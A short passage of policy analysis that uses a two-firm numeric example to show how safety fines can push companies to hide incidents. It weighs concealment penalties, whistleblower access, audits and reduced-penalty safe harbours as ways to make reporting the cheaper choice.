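Fining companies for safety violations gives them a new reason to hide any incident that might reveal a violation. In the two-firm example, with a fine of 20 for skipping safety, a firm whose skipped precaution causes an incident will pay the 20 if it reports the incident. If it instead hides the incident, it has a 50% chance of being caught and expects to pay only 10, so it stays silent.

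The law can correct this with a separate penalty for concealment. To make reporting the cheaper choice, that penalty must be more than 20 if the chance of discovery is 50%, but only more than 5 if the chance is 80%. Employees who can safely contact a regulator and auditors who can read internal logs make discovery more likely, which makes it easier to get honest reports from the company itself.

The safe harbours that Bommasani and colleagues recommend would also encourage honesty. But waiving the whole penalty would undo the safety standard, because a firm could skip the precaution, gain 15, and report without penalty if something went wrong. A reduced penalty works better. If a firm that reports pays 16 instead of 20, skipping the precaution is still unprofitable, and the extra penalty needed to deter concealment at a 50% chance of discovery falls from 20 to 12. Aviation's confidential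 reporting system avoids this problem by waiving penalties only for accidental violations.
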